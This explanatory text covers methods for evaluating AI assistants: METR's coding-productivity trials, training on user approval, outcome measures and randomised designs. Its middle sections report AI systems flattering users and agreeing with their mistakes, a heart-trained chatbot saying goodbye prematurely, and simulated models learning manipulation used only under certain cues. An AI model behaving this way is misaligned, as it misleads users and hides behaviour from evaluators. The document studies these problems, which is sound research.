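User surveys usually miss the people who gained least from a tool, but METR's second trial of AI coding tools lost people who expected to gain the most. The trial used newer tools and began in August 2025, some months after the first trial, which found a 19% slowdown. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they no longer trust the second trial's results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

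The trial covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and again randomly assigned whether developers could use AI on each task. AI changed task time by an estimated −18% (confidence interval −38% to +9%) among the 10 developers who had also taken part in the first trial, and by −4% (−15% to +9%) among the 47 new developers. Negative changes mean that tasks took less time, though METR's phrase "a speedup of -18%" is easy to misread as a slowdown. Both intervals include zero, so the trial doesn't firmly establish that AI saved time.

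METR had trouble finding developers willing to do half of their tasks without AI, even though it paid $50 an hour for work on their own projects. The cut from $150 an hour in the first trial probably contributed. Of the developers who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand.

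An invented example shows how this can hide a benefit. A developer has 100 tasks that would each take the same time by hand. AI cuts the time by 5% on 60 of them and by 50% on the other 40, an average of 23%. If she withholds those 40 from the trial, it will measure a saving of 5%. If she withholds only half of them, it will measure about 16%.

METR concludes that its estimates are probably too low, because developers withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to save the most time. This conclusion is reasonable even though developers' expectations were badly wrong in the first trial. A developer who expects a task to take two hours with AI instead of 20 can be very wrong and still save time. However, the later trial cannot show how much larger the true saving was.

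Lee bounds would not solve this problem, because the developers withheld tasks before the random assignment. The comparison was still fair for the tasks they submitted, but those tasks no longer represented their work as a whole. Attrition after the assignment makes the comparison unfair, and this trial had some of that too. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they abandoned the longest ones, work without AI would have looked faster than it was, which would also have hidden part of AI's benefit.

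The trial in which people gave up AI assistants had a similar limit. Zhao and colleagues admitted only people who were willing to stop using AI in exchange for $40 a week, so their results may not apply to those who depend on it most. The direction of this bias is harder to guess. Stopping might help the most dependent users more, because AI may have replaced more of their contact with other people, or it might be more stressful for them.

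METR has considered several other designs. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to accept work without AI. Researchers could also assign each developer to use AI on every task or on none. Developers would then have less reason to withhold particular tasks, but the keenest AI users would have more reason to refuse to take part, and the trial would need more developers to detect the same effect. Researchers could instead give everyone the same task.

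METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this last option. Participants had eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster, and were randomly assigned to use either Fable 5, a recent model from Anthropic, or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. Because nobody had to work without AI, keen users had no reason to refuse to take part, but the pilot measures only the newer model's advantage over the older one, not how much either helps compared with having no AI.

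## Assistants trained on user approval

Developers can automatically adjust an AI assistant's answers to raise its ratings. They record which replies users mark with a thumbs-up and train the next version to give more replies like them, or they try two versions on users and release the one users prefer. An evaluator who then asks users whether they like the assistant is measuring something the developer has already worked to increase. A farm hotline, by contrast, stays much the same whatever farmers tell an interviewer about it. The agronomist may like to please his callers, but nobody automatically adjusts his answers to please them.

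Users may like an assistant because it takes their side, not only because it helps them. Training an assistant on user approval can therefore strengthen *sycophancy*, its tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

### What a high rating predicts

Suppose a company has many versions of an assistant, and each version's average rating has two parts:

rating = true value + error

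The true value is how much the version helps people. The error is everything else that affects the rating, such as a cheerful tone. Suppose also that both parts follow a bell curve, that they are independent of each other, and that the error has three times the variance of the true value. (The variance is the square of the standard deviation.) On average, a version rated 2 units above the mean is then better than the mean by only

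2 × variance of value ÷ (variance of value + variance of error) = 2 × 1 ÷ (1 + 3) = 0.5 units

The other 1.5 units are error. A version can get a high rating because it is useful, because its error is favourable, or both. Errors vary more than usefulness, so they make up more of a typical high rating.

In this model, choosing the version with the highest rating still improves the assistant on average, and choosing from more versions improves it further. But the company overestimates the improvement fourfold. If the true value has a standard deviation of 1 unit, the best-rated of 10 versions will on average have a rating 3.1 units above the mean and a true value 0.8 units above it. For the best-rated of 100, the averages are 5 units for rating and 1.25 for true value.

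Collecting more ratings does not remove an error that most users share, such as a preference for a cheerful tone. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that people who compare replies under the same working conditions may be biased in the same direction, so the usual check for agreement would not remove the bias either.

### When an assistant can learn to produce the error

The calculation above assumes that each version's error is random and unrelated to how useful the version is. That assumption fails when an assistant is trained on user ratings, because training keeps changing the assistant in whatever way raises the rating. If flattery raises ratings more easily than accuracy does, training will produce flattery.

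In an invented example, each round of training can make the assistant either more accurate or more flattering. Accuracy adds 1 unit to both value and rating. Flattery adds 2 units to the rating but lowers the value by half a unit. Training that optimizes only for the rating will increase flattery every round, so after ten rounds the rating is up by 20 units and the value is down by 5. Applying the earlier formula to that rating increase would give an estimated gain in value of 20 ÷ 4 = 5 units.

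Real training is rarely so lopsided. In the usual method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, and a second program called a *reward model* learns to predict which reply they will prefer. The developer then trains the assistant to give replies that the reward model scores highly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes an assistant agree more often with a user's mistake. If *p* is the share of replies that agree with the mistake before training, and *β* is how hard the training pushes towards high scores, then for a weak push

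change in *p* ≈ *β* × *p*(1 − *p*) × (average score for agreeing − average score for correcting)

If 20% of replies agree with users' mistakes at the start, and the difference in scores and *β* are both 0.5, the share rises by 0.5 × 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.04, to 24%. If correcting replies score higher, the same training reduces sycophancy. Training increases sycophancy very little in an assistant that almost never agrees with mistakes, because *p*(1 − *p*) is close to zero.

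Shapira and colleagues then measured how often reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the assistant's answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) had earlier reported that the reward model behind Claude 2 sometimes scored sycophantic replies above truthful ones, but that optimising for its scores did not increase every kind of sycophancy.

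Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is stronger when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, because people tend to prefer replies that share their mistaken beliefs. They have not tested this, but it is a reason to expect more bias in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, who always rate their own conversations, than in ratings from people judging someone else's.

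### Hearts and goodbyes

Meta has tried training on users' reactions directly. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can put a heart on a reply, and do so for about one in 1,000. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts and used it alongside two others, one for helpfulness and one for safety. They randomly assigned users to one of three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight the hearts had in training.

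| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.7% |
| Moderate | +10% | −4% | 2.0% |
| High | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies that contain "bye" are twice as likely as others to get one. The version trained with the most weight on hearts learned to say goodbye to people who had not finished, in some cases turn after turn. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

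The fall in helpfulness is less certain evidence of harm, because the score comes from another reward model, trained on expert raters' preferences, and no one measured whether users were worse off. But a company that looked only at hearts would have chosen the third version, which had the lowest helpfulness score of the three.

A developer may spot repeated goodbyes by reading replies, but other learned errors could be harder to find. In the simulations in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), models trained on user feedback learned manipulative strategies that they used only when certain cues were present. Standard tests could miss these strategies, and so could an average rating if most users never encountered them.

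### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It completed the release on Friday 25 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company responded on Sunday by changing the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

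The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. The company called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment separating the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had said more simply that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback".

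Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests of ability and behaviour, but none of the tests that could decide a launch measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results, the small group who got the update seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' unease and released the update.

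OpenAI's A/B test failed because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Misjudged counterfactuals were not the problem, since the test had the comparison group that most user surveys lack. If the model had learned from thumbs ratings that users approve of agreeable replies, a test based on those ratings would count its agreeableness as an improvement. A larger test with the same measures would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision.

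User feedback was also among the signals that alerted OpenAI to the problem over the weekend. Both are user reports, but a complaint after two days of use draws on more experience than a thumbs-up on a single reply. OpenAI promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily in future. This should help if people tire of flattery, as they partly tired of the warm chatbots in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, but it will not help if they continue to like it.

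### How people rate advice that takes their side

Researchers can test whether users reward sycophantic personal advice by randomly assigning some users to receive it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first measured how common such advice was. They gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided in every case that the writer had behaved badly, but the models said the opposite in 51% of cases on average. In response to more general requests for advice, the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did.

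Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum and read an AI's reply, which either sided with them or told them they were wrong. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified. The table shows how much higher or lower the average ratings were with the sycophantic AI.

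| Participants' rating | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| I intend to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| The AI's response was of high quality | +9% | +9% |
| The AI is capable and reliable | +6% | +8% |
| I would use the AI again for this | +13% | +13% |

A developer who compared these two assistants on quality, trust or intended use would have picked the sycophantic one each time. Participants were no less likely to describe it as objective or fair, so asking them whether the advice was biased would not have revealed the sycophancy.

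The effect on people's intentions is harder to interpret. The comparison group's model was instructed to treat the person's behaviour as morally unacceptable, so the differences between the groups combine the effect of agreement with the effect of criticism. People who talked to that model may have become more apologetic than they would have been with no AI. In the second experiment, nobody knew who had been at fault, so apologising less may have been reasonable for some participants. Cheng and colleagues also did not check whether people later acted on their intentions.

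### Three weeks of agreement

In a later study, *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,400 US adults to four groups. Three groups each had 12 conversations over three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o. The fourth had no AI conversations and only completed the surveys at the start and end. The analysis covers 1,364 people. About 16% of those in the AI groups did not finish all 12 sessions, and 10% of the no-AI group did not complete both surveys.

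The conversations covered situations where agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. After each session, people who had talked to the sycophantic AI said they felt more understood than those who had talked to the neutral one. They also found the conversation more helpful, felt better and were more inclined to act on the advice. Their sense of being understood increased over the three weeks, even though the AI remembered nothing from one session to the next. Longer follow-up would therefore not have corrected this rating.

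Outside the conversations, Ibrahim and colleagues found no such advantage. People's general emotional well-being did not differ between the three AI groups. Compared with the neutral group, people who used the sycophantic AI were no more aware that they might be wrong and felt no better understood by other people. They spent as much time with others but were slightly less satisfied with that time, rating it 5.51 on a seven-point scale versus 5.70 in the neutral group.

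That last difference is about a fifth of a standard deviation, and Ibrahim and colleagues had registered the measure in advance as exploratory, so it needs confirmation. Both groups talked to an AI, so the difference shows only what agreement adds to the conversation. One possible explanation is that people who were told they were right came to think worse of their friends and relatives. The researchers tested this in a separate experiment with 1,099 people. They found that one conversation with the sycophantic AI did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's view less, than one with the neutral AI. This suggests that some of the effect in Cheng and colleagues' experiments came from the critical AI, though the two teams did not ask the same questions.

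In another experiment, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three versions, without knowing which was which, and chose the one they would most like to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic version. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

Users may give a developer better information when asked narrower questions. In a further experiment, 391 people rated the sycophantic AI clearly higher than the neutral one for emotional support and for making them feel good about themselves, but about the same for practical advice and new perspectives. A single thumbs-up combines all of these. Narrow questions don't fully solve the problem, since people in the three-week study rated the sycophantic conversations as more helpful.

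### What approval can still tell a developer

User approval is still useful to developers. Users know what they were trying to do, which expert raters often don't. Users can also tell when code fails to run or a reply misses the question, and OpenAI still considers thumbs data useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. On most of the questions Shapira and colleagues tested, the reward models gave a higher score to the reply that corrected the user.

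Meta's results support this too. Han and colleagues found that replies likely to earn a heart generally also scored well for helpfulness. The conflict between the two grew as they put more weight on hearts, but the version with moderate weight gained hearts with a fairly small loss of helpfulness. A 10-percentage-point higher share of hearts in a user's first-day feedback was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. But cheerful people may both give more hearts and stay longer. Returning is also weak evidence of benefit, since Cheng and colleagues' participants were more eager to return to the AI that made them less willing to repair their relationships.

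User approval is most informative when the assistant has not been trained to obtain it. An evaluator who compares two assistants by their ratings should therefore ask whether either developer used similar ratings to train its assistant or to choose which version to release. If only one did, its assistant may have higher ratings even if it is no more useful.

### What developers do to limit the problem

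After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI committed to testing for sycophancy before each release and to blocking a launch over a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that in early tests on real conversations, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users than with the latest GPT-4o. OpenAI still uses approval in training. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the part of the system that chooses which model answers a question learns from users' preferences, their switches between models and measured correctness. Measured correctness is a training signal that flattery cannot raise, but it is available only for questions with a checkable answer.

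High user satisfaction can conceal dependence on the assistant. In October 2025, OpenAI also added tests for replies that encourage unhealthy emotional reliance on ChatGPT. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that OpenAI's models should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. It reports that the new model did better than the previous one on difficult test conversations with under-18s about emotional reliance. These tests check whether replies follow OpenAI's rules, but they don't measure whether users become less dependent.

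Anthropic changed the source of the training signal so that it didn't depend on users' approval. Its report *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used a language model to search about 38,000 conversations in which people had asked Claude for personal advice. It found sycophancy in 9% of them, and in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users pushed back, compared with 9% when they didn't. Anthropic used the ways people push back to write artificial conversations about relationships. Claude produced two replies for each one, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave.

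Anthropic still used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to find difficult cases. When users click either thumb, they share the conversation with Anthropic. The company picked out conversations in which older models had been sycophantic and had the new models continue them. On this test, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic cautions that many things change between models, so it cannot say how much of the improvement came from the new training data. The grader was also a model, and it could miss some sycophancy if it shares Claude's blind spots.

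As a remedy, Shapira and colleagues propose keeping the ratings but subtracting a penalty whenever a reply agrees with a user's false belief. They prove that, with the right penalty, training makes the assistant no more sycophantic than it was before, while changing its other behaviour as little as possible. They have not trained a model this way. The method also needs a reliable detector of agreement, and an assistant could learn to agree in ways the detector misses, for example by leaving out inconvenient facts.

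All of these methods change or test what the assistant says. Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked instead. It suggests interviewing users some time after they received advice. Users would then have had time to see how things turned out, but the interviews would still rely on their own account of whether Claude had helped.

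## Choosing outcomes: records, well-being scales and checked reports

Users can't easily judge how much an assistant helped them, but they are often the best source on what is wrong with it. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) tested AI tools that teachers had designed for their own courses, such as tutors and role-play exercises. The researchers randomly assigned classes to introduce the tools immediately or a term later. At the end of the course, 1,157 students with the tools said what they would improve. About 23% asked for harder or more varied practice questions, 20% wanted a closer fit with the course, and 10% wanted more accurate answers. Teachers could not have learned this from exam results, and students could answer without guessing how they would have done without the tool.

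The same survey asked whether the tools had improved the educational experience. For every student who thought the tools had made it worse, 16 thought they had made it better. In proctored exams, classes with the tools scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than the control classes (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59), so the students were right that the tools helped. But in ordinary course evaluations, which both groups filled in, satisfaction was 0.11 standard deviations lower with AI, a difference that could be chance. An evaluator who compared only satisfaction would have missed the improvement in learning. A tutor that gives hints when students want answers could plausibly improve learning without raising satisfaction.

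User reports can also show who uses an assistant. A server may record that a phone number sent twelve questions, but not whether a farmer or her son typed them. Some outcomes, such as loneliness, exist only as experiences, so evaluators can learn about them only by asking. A phone company could count a student's calls, but a student who makes many calls can still be lonely.

### Two ways to ask about loneliness

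An evaluator could ask an app's users, "Did it make you less lonely?" or give users and a control group the same established loneliness scale. One common scale has three items, about lacking companionship, feeling left out and feeling isolated. People answer each from 1 (hardly ever) to 3 (often), so the total runs from 3 to 9. The total counts as a measured outcome here because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the app.

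In a randomised trial, the well-being scale avoids the counterfactual error because students only have to report how they feel now, not guess how they would have felt without the app. Any tendency to sound cheerful in surveys cancels out if it is equally strong in both groups, and surveying everyone who was offered the app includes those who stopped using it.

Courtesy, expectation, novelty and uneven dropout can still bias the comparison. An app that discusses moods every day could also change how people understand the questions. For example, someone who has learned to notice when her mind wanders may report more distraction, even if her mind wanders no more often than before.

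### Six weeks with Flourish

Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, used scales of this kind to test Flourish, a phone app for students. Its chatbot, Sunnie, asks students how they feel, talks with them and suggests activities such as keeping a journal or paying someone a compliment. In autumn 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges to get the app or join a waiting list. Students on the waiting list could use their college's usual support. Both groups received course credit for answering surveys at the start and after two, four and six weeks. The table shows average scores at the start and at week six.

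| Scale and range | With the app | Waiting list | Difference in change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive mood (0–36) | 18.9 → 19.4 | 18.5 → 17.2 | +1.7 |
| Negative mood (0–36) | 12.8 → 12.3 | 13.4 → 12.9 | About 0 |
| Loneliness (3–9) | 5.6 → 5.1 | 5.6 → 5.4 | −0.3 |
| Belonging on campus (0–10) | 5.6 → 6.1 | 5.6 → 5.7 | +0.4 |
| Mindfulness (0–30) | 15.2 → 15.0 | 15.4 → 13.7 | +1.5 |

Students with the app also improved on scales of resilience and general flourishing. The trial found no significant effect on depression, anxiety, stress or academic confidence. Cachia and colleagues suggest this is because the students were not patients and used the app lightly.

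At week six, students with the app scored 0.33 standard deviations higher on positive mood than students on the waiting list. They had also started slightly higher, and subtracting that initial difference leaves about 0.26. Most of the difference arose because the mood of students on the waiting list got worse during the term.

The final survey reached 74% of the app group and 70% of the waiting list. By Lee's method, that gap could move the estimate for positive mood by about 0.12 standard deviations in either direction, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. Six of the eight main scales changed significantly in the app's favour, but none would remain significant after a strict correction for eight tests. The scales are not independent, because a student who is in a good mood, or who wants to be kind about the app, may give better answers on all of them. Six such results are therefore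 weaker evidence than they would be from independent scales, where chance would rarely produce so many.

The main doubt is whether courtesy or expectation influenced the students' answers. The researchers told the app group that they would be using a "science-based well-being app", while the waiting list got nothing in its place. The result for negative mood is some evidence against simple flattery, since a student who was eager to please could also have claimed to be less sad. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out such effects. They note that 58% of users, when asked what using the app was like, described an improvement in their well-being. But they asked only users, so this question has all the weaknesses that the scales were meant to avoid. In the UK trial of personal advice, Luettgau and colleagues also asked people who had only chatted about hobbies about feeling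 better, and their answers were just as favourable.

Students in the trial also reported their own app use, by copying figures from a log on their phones. The paper gives an average of 3.5 days a week, but its fortnightly figures work out to about 2.6 days a week.

Cachia and Zhao work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board. A third author, Julian De Freitas, advises the company and holds shares in it. The researchers who recruited the students and collected the data declare no conflicts of interest, and the team registered its hypotheses in advance and published its data. These precautions make selective reporting less likely, but they don't rule out that students' expectations of the app influenced their answers. The trial is reasonable evidence that students offered Flourish reported feeling somewhat better than those on the waiting list, but weaker evidence that the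 chatbot's advice was the reason.

### Correcting answers with a checked subsample

For outcomes that leave a record, an evaluator can ask everyone and check some of the answers. Suppose a farm assistant recommends a soil test before buying fertiliser, and 70% of the farmers offered the assistant say they followed this advice. The evaluator picks some of them at random and looks them up in the soil laboratory's records. The records confirm 60% of the yes answers. They also show that 10% of the farmers who said no had their soil tested after all, perhaps because a relative sent the sample. The corrected share is

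0.70 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.42 + 0.03 = 0.45, or 45%

If the evaluator checks 100 yes answers and 100 no answers, this figure will typically be off by about 3.5 points. Checking 160 yes answers and 40 no answers would reduce the error to about 3 points with the same number of checks, because the yes answers are more common and less certain.

In a trial, the evaluator needs to check reports from both groups, because farmers who have received repeated messages about soil tests may be more likely to claim they had one, as some Kenyan farmers seem to have done with lime. The next table adds an invented control group, whose members say whether they had their soil tested.

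| | Offered the assistant | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Say they had a soil test | 70% | 50% |
| Yes answers that are true | 60% | 80% |
| No answers that are false | 10% | 10% |
| Corrected share | 45% | 45% |

The answers suggest that the assistant raised soil testing by 20 percentage points, but it had no effect. If the evaluator checked only the farmers with the assistant and assumed that the control group's answers were equally unreliable, she would estimate the control group's rate at 35% and report an effect of 10 points.

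Borrowing error rates from an earlier study carries the same risk. *Transportability of Outcome Measurement Error Correction* (Ackerman and Siddique, 2019) points out that most studies that check self-reports cover only people who are not receiving any programme. An evaluator who uses those studies still has to guess how the programme changes people's answers.

The checks can themselves be biased if people can refuse them. Isenberg, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the average treatment effect in cluster-randomized trials with misclassified outcomes*, faced this problem in a trial at American children's clinics. The trial compared two ways of getting clinicians to counsel parents on storing guns safely and offer them a free lock. Clinicians recorded at every visit whether they had done so. The researchers treated parents' own answers as the more accurate measure, but only a small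 share of parents completed the survey, and those who had received the counselling may have been more willing to do so. (This is another legitimate use of user reports, since a parent knows whether someone handed her a lock.)

In the soil-test example, every farmer who had a test might agree to a check, while half of those who did not have one refuse. Among the answers she could check, the evaluator would then confirm 75% of the yes answers and find 18% of the no answers false. The method would put the share of farmers who had a test at 58%, well above the true 45%.

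Isenberg and colleagues' approach starts from what people did and asks how they answered. Among the farmers she can check, 93% of those who had a test said yes, and so did 51% of those who did not. The refusals change neither percentage. If *x* is the true share of farmers who had a test, then

0.93*x* + 0.51(1 − *x*) = 0.70

which gives *x* ≈ 0.45. This works only if farmers who falsely said yes are no more likely to refuse than those who honestly said no. For farmers, that is doubtful. It is more plausible for the clinics, because parents did not know what the clinician had recorded.

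### When an early result can stand in for a late one

Some outcomes take years to appear, so evaluators look for an earlier result to use as a surrogate. In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice set out a condition that a surrogate must meet. Once an evaluator knows people's early results and starting characteristics, knowing who had the tool must not help her predict their later outcomes.

The condition can fail if the tool affects the late outcome in a way that the early result doesn't capture. It can also fail if something unmeasured influences both results, as *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains. For example, a student's motivation may improve both this month's exercise results and next year's exam result.

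A single early result rarely captures everything a treatment does. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines several early results into a prediction of the late outcome. The weight given to each comes from a second dataset that contains both early and late results. In an invented example, older school records show that each extra point in mathematics goes with a chance of graduating that is 0.5 percentage points higher, and each extra point in reading with one that is 0.3 percentage points higher. If an AI tutor raises mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2, the predicted effect on graduation is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.6 percentage points.

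That figure depends on three assumptions. The comparison between students with and without the tutor must be fair, which random assignment ensures. The two scores together must meet Prentice's condition. And scores must predict graduation in the same way for these students as for those in the older records. Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training experiment in California. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and used three other sites to learn how early results predict later employment. Riverside's results from the first six quarters were then enough to come close to the programme's measured effect on employment over nine years. The result is encouraging, but early employment is an unusually natural predictor of later employment.

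Schoolwork done with AI shows how the condition can fail. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand high-school students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Students using an ordinary chat interface got practice grades 48% higher than those of students without AI. When the researchers took the tool away, these students did 17% worse than those who had never had it. A student who got a good practice grade with AI had therefore probably learned less than one who got the same grade alone. A surrogate index built on records from before AI would have predicted a gain. A second version of the tool, with safeguards to protect learning, raised practice grades by 127% and largely avoided the later harm.

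An early test without AI is a better surrogate for lasting learning than work done with AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI. Students allowed to use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on an unaided test immediately afterwards and 0.21 higher a week later. Those who had AI write for them handed in better essays at first, but had no advantage when they wrote without it a week later. Only about seven students did this, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

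Contractor and Reyes also asked students who had been allowed to use AI how much it had changed their test scores, and asked the control group how much it would have changed theirs. The first group's estimates were close to the measured effect, while the control group's were too high. The users' estimates may have been accurate because a student who has just taken a test has a clear idea of what she knows.

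Companies that run online services have more experience with surrogates than most evaluators. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, gathered evidence from 15 platforms and found broad agreement that effects seldom change direction over time. In 95% of the 200 tests reviewed at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. Changes to content quality were an exception. When Facebook removed some of its quality filters for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years.

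A flattering assistant might follow the same pattern as clickbait. Even the reassuring results are mostly about whether early activity predicts later activity, not whether users benefit. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, since validating a surrogate requires one.

### What people would pay

Economists often measure the value of a product by the most that someone would pay for it. This measure has an advantage over any single record because a price can reflect benefits that the evaluator never thought to measure. An office worker whose speed and salary stay the same may still pay for an AI assistant that makes her day less tiring. If she has to spend her own money, as the cotton farmers in Gujarat did, she also has little reason to exaggerate out of politeness.

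However, a bid depends on how much money the bidder has. Suppose advice would earn a poor farmer 800 rupees and a rich one 400. The poor farmer might bid 40 rupees because he has no more cash before the harvest, while the rich one bids 200. Judged by their bids, the advice would seem worth more to the farmer who gains less from it.

People also have to judge what life would be like without the product, and they may get this wrong even when they pay. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020), a randomly chosen group of Facebook users deactivated their accounts for four weeks and reported greater well-being than the control group. Afterwards they used Facebook less and valued it less. The paper suggests that the usual methods may therefore overstate what such products are worth to their users. An evaluator of an AI assistant could ask users for bids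 before and after a few weeks without it. If the bids fell, the earlier ones may have partly reflected habit.

The amount a user is willing to pay also leaves out burdens on other people, such as teachers who have to deal with essays written by chatbots. And an assistant trained on approval could raise that amount without helping users more. Willingness to pay is therefore best used alongside a measured outcome, especially where the two might differ.

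### Outcomes for five kinds of assistant

A trial outcome should be available for both groups, and the assistant should not change how people record it. Reviewers' ratings of clinical notes do not meet the second requirement, because an assistant can improve the notes without improving the care.

Records of programmers' work have a similar weakness. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) counts pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program, that developers merge into the code within seven days, and checks whether anyone reverses them within 30 days of merging. But an assistant that splits the same work into smaller pull requests would raise the count. The check for reversals searches for the word "revert" in the titles of later pull requests, so it misses bugs that someone fixes without labeling the fix a revert.

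The outcomes in the table below are all usable in a randomised trial, although each has a fault that the evaluator should plan for.

| Assistant for | Measured outcome | Delay | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | Crop cut on a randomly chosen part of the field | One season | Costly, and omits what the farmer spent to get the harvest |
| Coding | Pull requests merged within 7 days and not reversed within 30 | About five weeks | Counts changes of any size equally and misses later maintenance |
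| Health | Unresolved illness or harm, judged by a panel that doesn't know who had the tool | Two weeks for common illnesses, years for many chronic ones | Serious failures are rare, so a trial needs a very large number of patients |
| Study | Proctored exam without AI | End of term | Covers only what the exam tests and misses skill in working with AI |
| Personal advice | Established well-being scale, with an active control | Several weeks or months | Relies on self-report, so courtesy and expectation can still affect answers |

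## Randomising, following and comparing users over time

An evaluation needs a fair comparison group even when its outcome is well chosen. Researchers who test farm advice have developed ways to keep comparisons fair, and most of these suit AI assistants with small changes. However, an assistant can change during a trial in ways that a farm input such as lime cannot.

### Choosing who gets the assistant

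Random assignment is easiest when the provider can control who gets the assistant. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) tested a GPT-4 business adviser for Kenyan entrepreneurs that replied over WhatsApp. Anyone could find its phone number, but it answered only people on an access list, so the control group could not use it.

A company that wants everyone to have its assistant can randomise when each user gets it. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running trials of how AI affects human performance. One of them pointed out that companies often release new technology in phases anyway, so a comparison need not take much extra work. The order has to be random, because if the company starts with its keenest customers, the ones still waiting are a poor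 comparison.

If anyone can already use the assistant, an evaluator can randomise encouragement, such as an invitation, a training session or reminders. Suppose 50% of the farmers who receive an invitation use the assistant, compared with 30% of the others, and the invited group harvests 1% more. Dividing 1% by the 20-point difference in use gives a gain of 5% for farmers who used the assistant because of the invitation. That figure is too high if the invitation also helped in some other way, such as by including a leaflet about fertiliser.

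The effect of having access to an AI assistant (the intention-to-treat effect) and the effect of using it are both worth reporting. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment with Alibaba's customer service agents, estimates them separately. Access helped agents at every level of earlier performance identify the customer's problem faster, but it shortened the whole chat mainly for the weaker agents.

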